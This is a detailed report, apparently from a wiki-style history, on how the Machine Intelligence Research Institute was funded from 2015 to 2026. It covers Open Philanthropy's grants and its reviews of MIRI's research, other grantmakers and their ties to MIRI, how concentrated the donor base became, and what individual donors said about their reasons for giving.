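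Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that the five results together were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. They also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. One paper, by MIRI researcher Benya Fallenstein and Kumar, was a clear exception, and its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Its subject was close to that of Kumar's small grant from the Future of Life Institute.

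MIRI had predicted that, even if it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. That prediction makes the poor reviews somewhat weaker evidence against the research. But an outside funder will struggle to judge the research if people can appreciate it only after long conversations with MIRI.

Open Philanthropy made the grant largely because it was unsure of its own assessment. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the research, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy also wanted to recognize MIRI's early work describing the alignment problem, get more people working on it, and compensate senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. It hoped that MIRI's new research agenda on machine learning would prove more useful.

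Open Philanthropy considered a much larger grant of about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations. It thought there was a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 as the figure that would best signal its attitude toward MIRI. This was about as much as it expected to give its stronger academic grantees, but much less than MIRI wanted.

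Soares had told Open Philanthropy that he would stop spending time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves. He said any further money would go into prizes for solving open problems in AI safety, for which MIRI wanted $5 million. By the end of 2017, MIRI had roughly that budget and level of reserves, but it was planning to grow beyond that size.

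### The three-year grant of 2017

Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that it would probably renew its support the next year and reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two years. In October 2017, it instead committed $3.75 million over three years. This was more than the roughly $3 million it had considered and rejected the year before, though the yearly amount was slightly lower.

Beckstead again led the investigation. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), the main reason for the increase was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation among machine-learning researchers. Open Philanthropy had previously found no one comparable who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several more grants in the field by then,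 so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement.

Logical induction was one of the five results in the 2016 review, but no outside reviewer had seen it. MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano reviewed it after an in-person presentation. One change by 2017 was that outsiders could read this result, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work.

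Open Philanthropy's overall opinion changed less than the size of the grant suggests. After considering its advisers' views and arguments, it was still skeptical that the research was valuable. But it now saw a much stronger case for the more modest claim that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Such a chance can be a good reason for a grant from a funder willing to back long shots. However, the claim is very hard to disprove, and the new evidence for it came mainly from one unnamed researcher.

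The 2016 grant was based partly on hopes for MIRI's machine-learning agenda, but MIRI reduced its work on that agenda in 2017. It had found these problems less obviously tractable than its other research.

MIRI recorded only the money it received each year. Its own total for 2017, which closely matches its tax return, includes a single payment of $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy. If MIRI had recorded the full amount Open Philanthropy had promised at once, its 2017 contributions would have been about $8.3 million, and the decline over the next two years would look much steeper.

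Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The first installment equaled 59% of MIRI's spending in 2017, but the second covered only 34% in 2018 because MIRI was growing quickly. Without additional support, the third would have covered 21% in 2019.

### Retraining grants in 2018

Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 in 2018 to fund three to six months of study for a few people with strong technical skills who wanted to move into alignment research. MIRI took no formal applications, and Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer who had recently joined its research staff, selected the candidates (MIRI, 2018). MIRI's review of 2018 reported that one of the two people it supported that year, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that studies responsible uses of AI. The grant added little to MIRI's own budget because the money went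 to people outside the organization.

### The committee's grant of 2019

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI a two-year grant to supplement the one from 2017. It added money that November, bringing the total to $2,652,500. Open Philanthropy's Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) explains MIRI's merits only by saying that the basic arguments for and against support were similar to those Open Philanthropy had published before.

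The committee was an experiment in deciding how much to give Open Philanthropy's largest grantees in the effective altruism community. As Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains, it consisted of staff and trusted outside advisers. The members read material from the organizations and discussed them, and then each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget. They could also vote to save some of the money for later. Each organization received the average of the amounts that members had proposed for it:

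grant = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Here vᵢ is the amount proposed by member i, and n is the number of members. On a committee of five, one member who proposed an extra $500,000 would raise the grant by $100,000. Two members who proposed $2 million each would secure a grant of $800,000 even if the other three proposed nothing. Open Philanthropy chose averaging over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgment. Because the proposals were averaged, the size of MIRI's grant does not show how many members thought MIRI deserved one.

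Open Philanthropy said it did not think it was giving these organizations as much oversight and vetting as it ideally would, and it warned that individual donors sometimes believed its investigations were "deeper than is actually the case". In 2016 it had set a stricter standard, writing that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for MIRI after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. The positive review of 2017 may have met that condition. The 2019 announcement mentions no new assessment of the research, most of which MIRI was by then keeping private.

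Open Philanthropy gave no payment schedule for the new grant, so the amount it paid in 2019 can only be estimated. The last $1.25 million of the 2017 grant was due that year. If the new grant was paid in two equal parts, the first would have added $1.33 million. The total of about $2.6 million would have covered 43% of MIRI's spending, close to the half that Open Philanthropy had aimed for in 2017.

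The first payment very probably arrived in 2019. Karnofsky (2020), in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, reported a median of 13 days between recommending a grant that year and paying it. But MIRI almost certainly did not receive the entire new grant in 2019. Added to the final $1.25 million, the December fundraiser and the Long-Term Future Fund's $50,000, it would have slightly exceeded the contributions on MIRI's tax return, even before counting any other gifts. The true figure could be somewhat below $2.6 million if Open Philanthropy intended the money it added in November for 2020.

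### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

BERI gave MIRI $100,000 in September 2017 and another $100,000 during that December's fundraiser. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists the September grant as one of the two that opened BERI's grants program. The other was $100,000 for the Future of Life Institute.

The timeline does not include BERI's reasons for supporting MIRI. In an application to Open Philanthropy earlier that year, BERI described how it chose projects. Its executive director considered how much good each task would do and whether someone else could do it, and consulted BERI's advisers. But BERI (2017) was describing practical help for researchers, such as running events and maintaining websites, and may have handled cash grants differently.

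Andrew Critch, who founded BERI in early 2017 and ran it as a volunteer, had joined MIRI as a researcher in September 2015. He therefore knew MIRI's work much better than most funders did, but he was a less independent judge of it.

It is unclear who paid for BERI's first grant to MIRI, $200,000 in September. BERI had only about $50,000 available when it applied to Open Philanthropy, and the $403,890 it then received was for its own staff and for work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, so another donor probably supplied the grant money. Tallinn gave the grants program about $5 million in December, the largest gift in the timeline, so he may well have paid for MIRI's second grant.

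### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund is one of several run by EA Funds, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Beckstead managed it alone until the autumn of 2018, while also working at Open Philanthropy. In July 2018 he granted all the money left in the fund, including $488,994 to MIRI, about 53% of the total.

In EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018), he referred readers to Open Philanthropy's write-ups for his opinions of the recipients and did not make a new case for MIRI's research. He thought the recipients' work was "much less funding constrained than it used to be" and suggested they use the money to save staff time or raise productivity, for example by paying for better electronics or childcare. He said they could also raise salaries or spend the money on something else that seemed more useful.

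Beckstead set the grants roughly in proportion to each organization's staff numbers, but gave MIRI somewhat more because donors had shown more interest in the Long-Term Future Fund than in the second fund he was emptying at the same time. He did not consider university-based groups, whose rules would have made this kind of spending difficult. MIRI therefore benefited from being independent of a university, although this had often made academic recognition harder to win.

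A team of five, chaired by the entrepreneur Matt Fallshaw, then took over the fund. The other members were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. In their first round, they gave MIRI $40,000 of the $95,500 they distributed. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) explains the decision in three sentences, saying that MIRI wanted money for its new research directions, that the team considered these one promising approach, and that MIRI expected to use additional funding productively. The team was hurrying to finish before the end-of-year giving season and acknowledged that it did not have time to evaluate many promising applications.

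The fund's next grant to MIRI, $50,000 in March 2019, came with a much fuller explanation. The team combined independent voting with discussion, and the member most enthusiastic about each grant usually wrote the case for it. Habryka wrote the case for MIRI in EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), calling it one of the most competent teams trying to improve the long-term future. He saw logical induction as some evidence that MIRI's methods could produce progress, though he was unsure how useful the result would be. He also trusted the staff because they had worked on alignment when it brought them little money or status.

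Habryka kept the grant small because MIRI was already well enough funded that a little extra money would probably do more good elsewhere. In the same round, the fund gave $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which Habryka had more doubts about. The center had skipped its fundraiser the previous autumn and, without the grant, might have had to lay off much of its staff. Grant size could thus depend more on an organization's immediate needs than on how highly the fund rated its work.

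Habryka was not sure this was the right approach. If a few organizations do far more good than the rest, a funder might do better to keep giving to the best even after they have filled their most urgent needs. But it is hard to know in advance which these are, and too much money can lead an organization to hire too quickly or lose focus. He ended up confused about how much good a larger grant to MIRI would do.

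### How independent the approvals were

Beckstead led or made the decision on three grants to MIRI totaling $4.7 million, more than half of what the table shows the four grantmakers promised. He also provided some of BERI's first money. According to EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017), Critch asked for $50,000 and Beckstead gave him the $14,838 then in the Long-Term Future Fund; the rest came from other sources. Two months later, Beckstead investigated a $100,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to the Future of Life Institute, according to a copy of the grant record on Longterm Wiki. He remained an adviser to the Long-Term Future Fund after its new team took over.

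Dewey investigated the $403,890 grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017). He and Beckstead were the two Open Philanthropy staff members who publicly recommended MIRI to individual donors in December 2016. Tallinn, who already had ties to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, was the largest known donor to BERI in 2017.

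Some of the people choosing the Long-Term Future Fund's grants also worked with MIRI. When the fund's new team took over, Fallshaw was dividing his time between MIRI in Berkeley and his home in Melbourne, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*. MIRI's review of 2018 mentions a summer intern named Alex Zhu, almost certainly the fund's member of that name. The fund's explanations of its two grants to MIRI do not mention either connection or whether Fallshaw and Zhu took part in the decisions. Fallshaw left the team in mid-2019, when Wage became chair, according to the Centre's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019).

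Open Philanthropy also had connections to MIRI. Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, had joined GiveWell in 2015, although Open Philanthropy did not name him among those who made the 2016 decision. Christiano had written papers with MIRI's researchers, and Open Philanthropy asked for recent work partly so that he would not review his own. Its description of how the 2019 committee worked did not list the members, so any overlap is unknown.

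These connections mattered partly because funders considered one another's decisions. Habryka's reasons for trusting MIRI included its support from Open Philanthropy, BERI, the Future of Life Institute and Tallinn. These four endorsements were not fully independent, because Tallinn had helped found one of the organizations and had given millions to another, and a former MIRI researcher ran BERI. A donor who treated the Long-Term Future Fund's 2018 grant as another endorsement would mostly have been counting Beckstead's opinion twice.

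Some overlap was probably unavoidable, since very few people then worked on AI safety and even fewer could understand MIRI's research. Familiarity also did not guarantee large grants. Beckstead and Dewey gave MIRI a third of the yearly amount they had considered in 2016, and the new Long-Term Future Fund team gave it only $90,000 in its first two rounds. In a joint statement copied on Longterm Wiki, staff of EA Funds and Open Philanthropy later acknowledged that the two had historically shared staff and said they were trying to separate them further.

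The most independent assessments came from Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers. Most of the 2016 reviewers were unimpressed by the papers they read. The machine-learning researcher consulted in 2017 was enthusiastic about a result that none of the earlier reviewers had seen.

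## Who the donors were and how concentrated support became

Grantmakers and people with new cryptocurrency fortunes provided most of the growth in MIRI's income, but nearly all of its donors were ordinary individuals. MIRI counted 491 contributors in 2015, 571 in 2016, 745 in 2017 and 637 in 2018. From 2015 to 2018, the number of contributors rose by 30% while yearly contributions more than tripled, and a growing share of the money came from a handful of donors.

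### Donor counts and retention

MIRI's published percentage changes do not match these counts. MIRI reported a 38% increase in 2017, but 745 is 30% more than 571. For 2018, it reported a 16% decrease, while the counts give 14.5%. MIRI often revises its published contributions data, so it probably compared each new count with a revised count for the previous year. Its percentages would imply revised counts of about 540 contributors for 2016 and 758 for 2017. MIRI may have merged duplicate records for 2016, but it did not explain the difference.

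The number of donors fell by 108 in 2018 because the number of new donors fell by 27%, while the number of returning donors kept growing. Since 108 is 27% of 400, at least about 400 of the 745 donors in 2017 had probably never given before. This estimate would be too high if fewer lapsed donors also came back in 2018, but many of the 2017 donors would still have been new to MIRI.

MIRI reported that 45% of its 2015 donors (about 221 of 491) gave again in 2016, a rate it considered typical of US charities. These 221 donors gave about $1.41 million, 89% as much as all 491 had given the year before. They averaged about $6,400 each, twice the average for all donors in 2015. MIRI was losing small donors at an ordinary rate and keeping most of the large ones, some of whom gave more.

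The 89% retention figure is sensitive to single gifts. In 2015 an anonymous one-time donor gave MIRI $219,000, which was 14% of the year's contributions. Blake Borgeson's $300,000 gift in 2016 was equal to 19% of the 2015 total. If Borgeson had also given in 2015, his 2016 gift would count toward retention, and without it the figure would be about 70%. That would still be well above the 46% average that MIRI quoted for other charities.

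About 350 of the 571 donors in 2016 had not given in 2015. They contributed around $875,000, of which Open Philanthropy gave $500,000.

### The share of the three largest givers

MIRI did not publish a full list of gifts for any year, but its annual reviews mention many of the largest. For each year, the table adds up the gifts from the three largest donors whose amounts are known. It uses MIRI's own yearly totals.

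| Year | Three largest known givers | Combined gifts | Share of contributions | Everyone else gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Anonymous donor; Future of Life Institute; REG and its parent foundation | $522,966 | 33% | $1.06 million |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy; Blake Borgeson; REG | $893,548 | 39% | $1.39 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy; anonymous ether investor; Vitalik Buterin | $3,024,970 | 52% | $2.82 million |
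| 2018 | Open Philanthropy; anonymous ether investor in Canada; Long-Term Future Fund | About $2.95 million | 58% | $2.15 million |

For 2017, the calculation is:

$1,250,000 + $1,010,000 + $764,970 = $3,024,970

$3,024,970 ÷ $5,849,500 = 51.7%

These shares are lower bounds. MIRI might not have mentioned a gift large enough to put another donor in the top three, or smaller gifts from donors in the table, and either would raise the share. The 2017 and 2018 figures are probably close to the truth, because an unmentioned gift from another donor would have had to exceed $765,000 in 2017 or $529,000 in 2018 to raise them. The 2015 figure is less certain, since a gift of $140,000 would have been enough.

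The bounds depend on counting a grantmaker or fundraising group as one giver, although REG and the Long-Term Future Fund passed on money from many people. In 2015, the two givers other than REG and its parent foundation supplied 24% of contributions. For 2018, replacing the Long-Term Future Fund with PokerStars, which gave $115,000, lowers the share from 58% to about 50%. Keeping the fund but using the higher total on MIRI's 2018 tax return lowers the 58% to 53%.

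It makes sense to count a fund as one giver when judging how much MIRI depended on a few decisions. Nick Beckstead had approved or investigated two grants that brought MIRI $1.74 million in 2018, about a third of its contributions that year.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy may have supplied more than half of MIRI's contributions. The last payment of its 2017 grant equaled 27% of the year's total, and counting half of the new two-year grant would raise this to 57%. BERI may also have been a large giver that year. MIRI's November 2021 contributor list shows $1,101,000 from BERI, $901,000 more than its two 2017 grants combined. MIRI did not mention BERI among the highlights of 2018, so most of the additional $901,000 probably came after 2018.

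Donors outside the top three gave twice as much in 2018 as in 2015, but the top three's share still rose because their gifts grew more than fivefold.

The year 2015 was also an unusually low starting point, because MIRI had just lost Thiel as a donor and McCaleb's gifts had ended. The two had supplied about half of its contributions in 2013. By this measure, MIRI was about as dependent on its two largest donors in 2018 as it had been in 2013, although the sums were much larger and more staff relied on them.

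Apart from Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest donors rarely remained among its largest for long. The anonymous donor of 2015 did not give again, and the Future of Life Institute's payments fell by half in 2016. Borgeson gave only about $50,000 in all other years combined up to late 2021. Buterin did not make another gift on the scale of his 2017 one until 2021, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave MIRI less than a tenth as much in 2019 as in 2018. MIRI therefore had to replace much of its largest support every year, which made its income very hard to forecast.

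### Growth without Open Philanthropy and cryptocurrency

Excluding Open Philanthropy's grants and all cryptocurrency gives a rough measure of how fast MIRI's other support was growing. MIRI reported cryptocurrency's share of its contributions only for 2017 (42%) and 2018 (23%).

| Year | All contributions | Open Philanthropy | Cryptocurrency | Remainder | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.58 million | None | Not reported | $1.58 million | |
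| 2016 | $2.29 million | $0.50 million | Not reported | $1.79 million | 13% |
| 2017 | $5.85 million | $1.25 million | $2.46 million | $2.14 million | 20% |
| 2018 | $5.10 million | $1.40 million | $1.17 million | $2.53 million | 18% |

The remainder grew by about 17% a year, which is healthy for most charities but was far too slow to support MIRI's expansion. It would have covered 96% of MIRI's spending in 2015 and 69% in 2018. Even with another 18% growth in 2019, it would have covered only about half of that year's expenses.

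The 2018 figure assumes that the 23% includes the $1.02 million gift from the ether investor in Canada. MIRI did not say so, and because the money came through Rethink Charity, MIRI could have recorded it as an ordinary donation. The remainder would then be only $1.51 million, lower than in 2016. The larger figure is much more likely, because the smaller one would mean that other people gave $1.17 million in cryptocurrency during a slump, and MIRI mentioned no such gifts.

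Some of the growth came from other grantmakers, which gave MIRI $83,309 in 2016, $200,000 in 2017 and $529,000 in 2018. The Future of Life Institute apparently gave nothing in 2017, although it still owed MIRI a payment under its 2015 grants. Its total on the 2021 contributor list, $250,252, equals what MIRI received from it in 2015 and 2016 combined.

The remainder after these grants rose from $1.70 million in 2016 to $2.00 million in 2018, about 8% a year. This is the closest available estimate of support from individuals, employers and matching sponsors who gave in ordinary money. MIRI's spending more than doubled over the same two years. The estimate could be too high or too low, because the 2016 figure may include a little cryptocurrency and the 2018 tax return shows about $400,000 more in contributions than MIRI's own total.

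### Longtime and new individual donors

Before Open Philanthropy's first grant, MIRI relied on a small group of wealthy individuals, several of whom were still giving a decade later. The largest donor among those still giving was Jaan Tallinn, who had given $1,085,447 by November 2021. He was more important than his direct gifts suggest, because he also financed much of BERI's grantmaking.

Loren Merritt, a programmer who developed the widely used video compression program x264, had given $750,000 by the same date. MIRI listed him as having given at least $500 since 2015, but did not say how much of the $750,000 he gave in that period. Little is public about some of MIRI's main supporters, including Merritt. MIRI has published his total and profession but not his reasons for giving.

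Edwin Evans and Richard Schwall sponsored the summer 2014 matching drive with Tallinn. By late 2021, Evans had given $564,197 and Schwall $473,730. Evans co-founded the company Linc Global. He also chaired MIRI's board without pay from 2015 to 2019, according to the tax returns on ProPublica. Schwall founded a group called Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, where MIRI lists his title as "Chief Financier".

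Borgeson was the most important new individual donor of 2016. He is a computational biologist who had published in *Nature* and co-founded Recursion Pharmaceuticals, which uses machine learning to look for drugs. He had led the company's machine-learning work as chief technology officer. After his $300,000 gift he helped MIRI recruit engineers, and the tax returns list him as an unpaid director from 2018. Because MIRI was trying to hire programmers, his experience gave it a reason besides money to want him on the board.

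Two of the five directors in 2018 and 2019 were therefore major donors. Two others, Yudkowsky and Soares, were paid staff, which left Anna Salamon as the only director who was neither. Charities often have donors on their boards, and large donors have good reason to watch how a charity spends their money. But the two donors on MIRI's board had already decided that its work was worthwhile, so the board was not well placed to provide an outsider's view of the research.

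A sixth person, Matthew Fallshaw, was a director from at least 2014 until 2017 and became chair of the Long-Term Future Fund's new team in 2018.

By November 2021, Tallinn, Merritt, Evans, Schwall and Borgeson had given MIRI about $3.2 million in total. That equals 16% of the contributions MIRI received from 2015 to 2019, but much of the money came before 2015, so their share in those years was lower. Open Philanthropy paid MIRI between $4.4 million and $5.7 million in the same period, or 22% to 29% of contributions. Donations from MIRI's longtime patrons had sustained it when it was small, but were not large enough to pay for its growth.

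### Donors on the staff and in the online community

MIRI's public list of contributors includes many people who worked for it at some point. The list gives each donor's total for all years combined, so it does not show what anyone gave between 2015 and 2019. These totals include matching money that the donor's gifts attracted. The list leaves out anyone who gave less than $5,000 or did not want recognition.

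Patrick LaVictoire, who joined as a researcher in March 2015, gave $117,199, the most of any employee on MIRI's donor list. Buck Shlegeris gave $72,684, Scott Worley $50,005 and Soares $33,230. The list also includes researchers Jesse Liptrap, Nick Tarleton, Sam Eisenstat and Ryan Carey, office manager Aaron Silverbook and later employee Jeremy Schlatter. As of the list's April 2026 update, these ten people had given about $385,000 over all years. That is equal to less than 2% of the contributions MIRI received from 2015 to 2019, so staff were a minor source of money.

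Some employees had clearly donated before MIRI hired them. Liptrap joined in 2017, but the 2021 list includes him among past contributors, which means he had given less than $500 since 2015. Nearly all of his roughly $30,000 must therefore have come at least two years before he was hired. Soares's gifts also came almost entirely before 2015, and he became a MIRI researcher in 2014.

Shlegeris later influenced whom MIRI hired. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a question-and-answer session in November 2019, he said he spent about half of his time on recruitment and outreach. He handled intake for MIRI's workshops and conducted most of the technical interviews for engineering jobs. He also led a road trip along the East Coast to meet Slate Star Codex readers and visit effective altruism groups, as MIRI was looking for staff among some of the same people who gave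 it money.

The list includes several well-known writers from this community. Scott Siskind, who writes Slate Star Codex under the name Scott Alexander, gave $45,500. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave $35,728, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave $25,010. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who became an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, gave $33,104. Ben Hoskin, an investment analyst who publicly recommended MIRI in December 2016, gave $94,369.

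This overlap made MIRI's support fairly stable at the lower levels. People who read the same blogs, attended the same events and had friends on the staff had many reasons to keep giving, which may help explain why the larger donors of 2015 were so loyal. The overlap also makes the number of donors a poor measure of how many people had independently examined MIRI's research.

### The contact with Jeffrey Epstein

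During the slow fundraiser of October 2016, Yudkowsky exchanged emails about MIRI with Jeffrey Epstein, who had pleaded guilty in 2008 to procuring a minor for prostitution. Epstein asked when the drive had begun, and Yudkowsky replied the next day, after asking Soares why donations were coming in slowly. The emails contain no offer of money.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI said in 2019 that Epstein had approached the organization in 2016 while looking for groups to fund, and that MIRI had decided against pursuing it. Yudkowsky later wrote that Epstein offered $300,000 and that MIRI refused it after looking into him more closely. He stressed that he was writing from memory, relying partly on what colleagues had told him, and had not checked the records himself. The offer would have matched Borgeson's gift, the largest MIRI received from an individual that year.

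Yudkowsky also recalled that in 2009 Epstein gave $50,000 to an open-source software project that the institute was letting use its charitable status to receive donations. He said nobody at the institute noticed Epstein's name at the time.

### From 2020 to 2026

MIRI depended even more on a few donors after 2019. By November 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $7.7 million on top of its grants through 2019. The two cryptocurrency gifts of May 2021 made up 77% of that year's $25.8 million in contributions. Open Philanthropy, Buterin and the returning anonymous investor together provided more than 60% of everything MIRI received from 2010 to 2021.

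Contributions then fell sharply to $1.6 million in 2022. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025) shows $1,200,992 for 2023 and $595,907 for 2024, the lowest since at least 2010. MIRI spent $6.5 million in 2024, so contributions covered about 9% of its expenses. It earned slightly more from its investments than from donors that year. Its net assets fell from $29.6 million at the end of 2021 to $15.2 million at the end of 2024.

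The totals were low partly because MIRI held no fundraisers in these years and could cover its spending with gifts from 2021. But it also gained very few new supporters. The number of people and organizations that had ever contributed rose by 217, from 4,596 in November 2021 to 4,813 in April 2026. MIRI estimated that 195 new donors gave in the December 2025 drive alone. If both figures are accurate, it gained only about twenty new donors in the rest of that period.

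The drive had a goal of $6 million and raised about $3.4 million. Individual donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking program financed largely by Tallinn, added $1.6 million in matching funds. According to MIRI, 155 returning donors gave 62% of the individual donations, or about $7,200 each. New donors averaged about $3,500. Evans, Schwall and Borgeson were among the roughly 50 people who gave around $5,000 or more.

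MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising the rest, but in January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the goal, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million soon afterward. Moskovitz was already the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, but MIRI credited this gift to him personally. The gift was equal to about two-thirds of the total Open Philanthropy had given MIRI since 2016.

These gifts and the drive brought in about $16.3 million in a few months and roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz, the anonymous donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 89% of the money, and the drive's roughly 350 individual donors gave the other 11%.

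## Why donors gave, and why some held back

Most of MIRI's donors never said publicly why they gave. The few who did were mainly writers and researchers in the effective altruism community, and most of their gifts were small. Their statements are most useful when compared with when the money arrived.

The table gives four explanations for the growth in MIRI's income and what each predicts about who gave and when.

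| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Donors admired MIRI's technical results | Gifts rise after important papers and mention them, and fall when MIRI publishes less |
| Donors trusted the staff and thought the problem neglected | People give despite doubts about the research, and those who know MIRI keep giving when it publishes little |
| People who already believed in MIRI became richer | The largest gifts follow asset prices, whatever MIRI has published |
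| Smaller donors followed a large funder | The number of donors rises after Open Philanthropy's grants and falls after its criticism |

Several of these reasons could contribute to the same gift. Someone who had read LessWrong for years might trust Yudkowsky, make money on ether, and then give after hearing that Open Philanthropy had increased its support.

New cryptocurrency wealth accounts for much of the 2017 jump in donations, but it does not explain why people without such gains kept giving, or why the newly rich chose MIRI over other charities.

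### Giving despite doubts

Owen Cotton-Barratt gave to MIRI for the first time in December 2016. He was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford, and had talked with MIRI's researchers several times over about three years. He doubted that their agenda would solve the alignment problem, but he had similar doubts about every other agenda and wanted people to pursue several at once.

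His opinion of MIRI's approach had hardly changed, but the field had. Two or three years earlier, he had thought it more urgent to get mainstream AI researchers working on safety, which MIRI was poorly placed to do. By 2016 that was happening, and the newer groups needed good people more than money. MIRI had possible recruits but had just missed its fundraising target. He guessed that this made MIRI, compared with other technical safety groups, 5 to 20 times as attractive a place to donate as a place to work, though he was unsure of the number.

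Cotton-Barratt also thought Open Philanthropy had judged MIRI's progress unfairly when it compared the work to that of an unsupervised graduate student. He knew doctoral students in mathematics at Oxford and found it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of some of the most talented of them. He saw value in stating a problem mathematically for the first time, even if the theorems that followed were easy.

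Jacob Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, replied that the reviewers had cared about this too, and quoted one who had asked why a paper's definitions were the right ones. Cotton-Barratt accepted the correction. He still gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt when it explained its work poorly, while Open Philanthropy suspected that there might be less to explain. His trust had some basis in experience, since MIRI's researchers had once tried for over a year to show him why decision theory mattered for AI safety before they succeeded.

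Muehlhauser also gave to MIRI that year and found his reasons strikingly similar. He worked at Open Philanthropy by then but had taken no part in its decision on the grant.

Daniel Dewey and Nick Beckstead suggested MIRI to individual donors the same month, in a list that Open Philanthropy published. The list described its entries as reasonably strong options, not necessarily the best available. Dewey wrote that MIRI was ready to use more money, that no other organization focused so fully on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and that its pessimism added useful variety to the field. He also praised MIRI for focusing on whatever it judged most effective, although he disagreed with its judgment. None of his reasons was a technical result. In 2017 he estimated a roughly 10% chance that MIRI's work on highly reliable agents would be very helpful.

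Beckstead added that his view of AI risk had moved closer to Yudkowsky's. Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, whose judgment he trusted on this subject, had told him that Open Philanthropy's grant should have been larger, though both had connections to MIRI. Others he trusted were very unenthusiastic, and he warned that they would probably say less in public. The published statements therefore probably make MIRI look more widely admired than it was.

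Some donors gave only a little because of their doubts. The blog post *2016 Donations* (2016) describes a small gift made as a "vote of support" despite uncertainty about how useful MIRI's output was. It credits MIRI with helping to popularize the problem early and being one of the few places that did technical work on it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was much more enthusiastic when he gave $10,000 in December 2017. He knew Yudkowsky and Soares and trusted them to do what they thought best for the world. He also admired the research, especially functional decision theory, MIRI's account of how to choose when other agents may be reasoning in the same way. He said it had improved his own decisions. Mowshowitz avoided matching offers so that his gift would clearly signal what he believed. But some of his reasons rested on private information, which his readers had to take on trust.

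Most of these statements fit the explanation based on trust and neglect. But they are a skewed sample, because donors who gave because a friend did, or because their investments had done well, had little reason to write an essay about it.

### Gifts after logical induction

MIRI announced its logical induction paper on September 12, 2016, four days before it opened its fall fundraiser. The fundraiser started slowly and missed its target, so the paper evidently did not bring a surge of donations right away.

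Ben Hoskin's gift is the clearest case of an individual donation that followed the paper. That December, Hoskin compared AI safety charities by weighing the papers each had produced against its budget. He called "Logical Induction" very impressive and included it among the five most valuable papers of the year, along with two others that MIRI researchers had written or co-written. He was more confident that FHI's research would be useful, but thought that nobody else would do MIRI's work if MIRI stopped. He decided to give to both, but somewhat more to MIRI.

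Hoskin had already donated to MIRI for years, so he might well have given without the new paper. In his review the following year, under the pen name Larks, he found no paper as strong as the best of 2016. He called MIRI's work a "long-shot bet" on its particular view of the problem, but still thought the organization "basically irreplaceable".

Other donors gave logical induction less weight. Mowshowitz thought it impressive but valued functional decision theory more, and Cotton-Barratt singled out a result on the foundations of game theory. One person considering a gift in December 2016, partly because of logical induction, first wanted to know what researchers outside MIRI thought of it. The paper is known to have affected MIRI's income mainly through Open Philanthropy, whose $3.75 million grant in 2017 was far larger than any individual gift known to cite it.

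### The 2016 review and the slow autumn

Open Philanthropy published its critical review in the same month as the logical induction paper. Gregory Lewis, who had been disappointed with MIRI's accomplishments since 2012, discussed the review with Soares in the comments on MIRI's fundraising appeal. He thought MIRI could hardly have hoped for a fairer hearing, since some of the people involved had worked with it before. He thought MIRI was unlikely to convince AI researchers in general if it could not convince Dewey after all that effort.

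Lewis suggested two ways the review might have reduced donations. Some donors might have taken it as an argument against further growth and given only enough to keep MIRI's income steady. Others might have become less enthusiastic and given to other AI safety groups instead.

Soares replied that the reviewers had looked for difficulty in the wrong place. The proof in one of the papers had taken less than a week, he said, and the hard part had been finding the right questions to ask. Before the review, he had estimated only an 8% chance that outside reviewers would call that paper good. But he agreed that a cautious donor could reasonably wait for clearer success. He also accepted that some less cautious donors might stop giving when they learned how much Dewey and MIRI disagreed.

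The slow fundraiser is consistent with Lewis's account, but the strong December is harder to reconcile with it. MIRI received roughly $555,000 in the last seven weeks of the year, about $430,000 of it in December. If MIRI counted both figures in the same way, the other $125,000 came in November, so giving had begun to recover before Cotton-Barratt, Hoskin, Dewey and Beckstead made their public recommendations.

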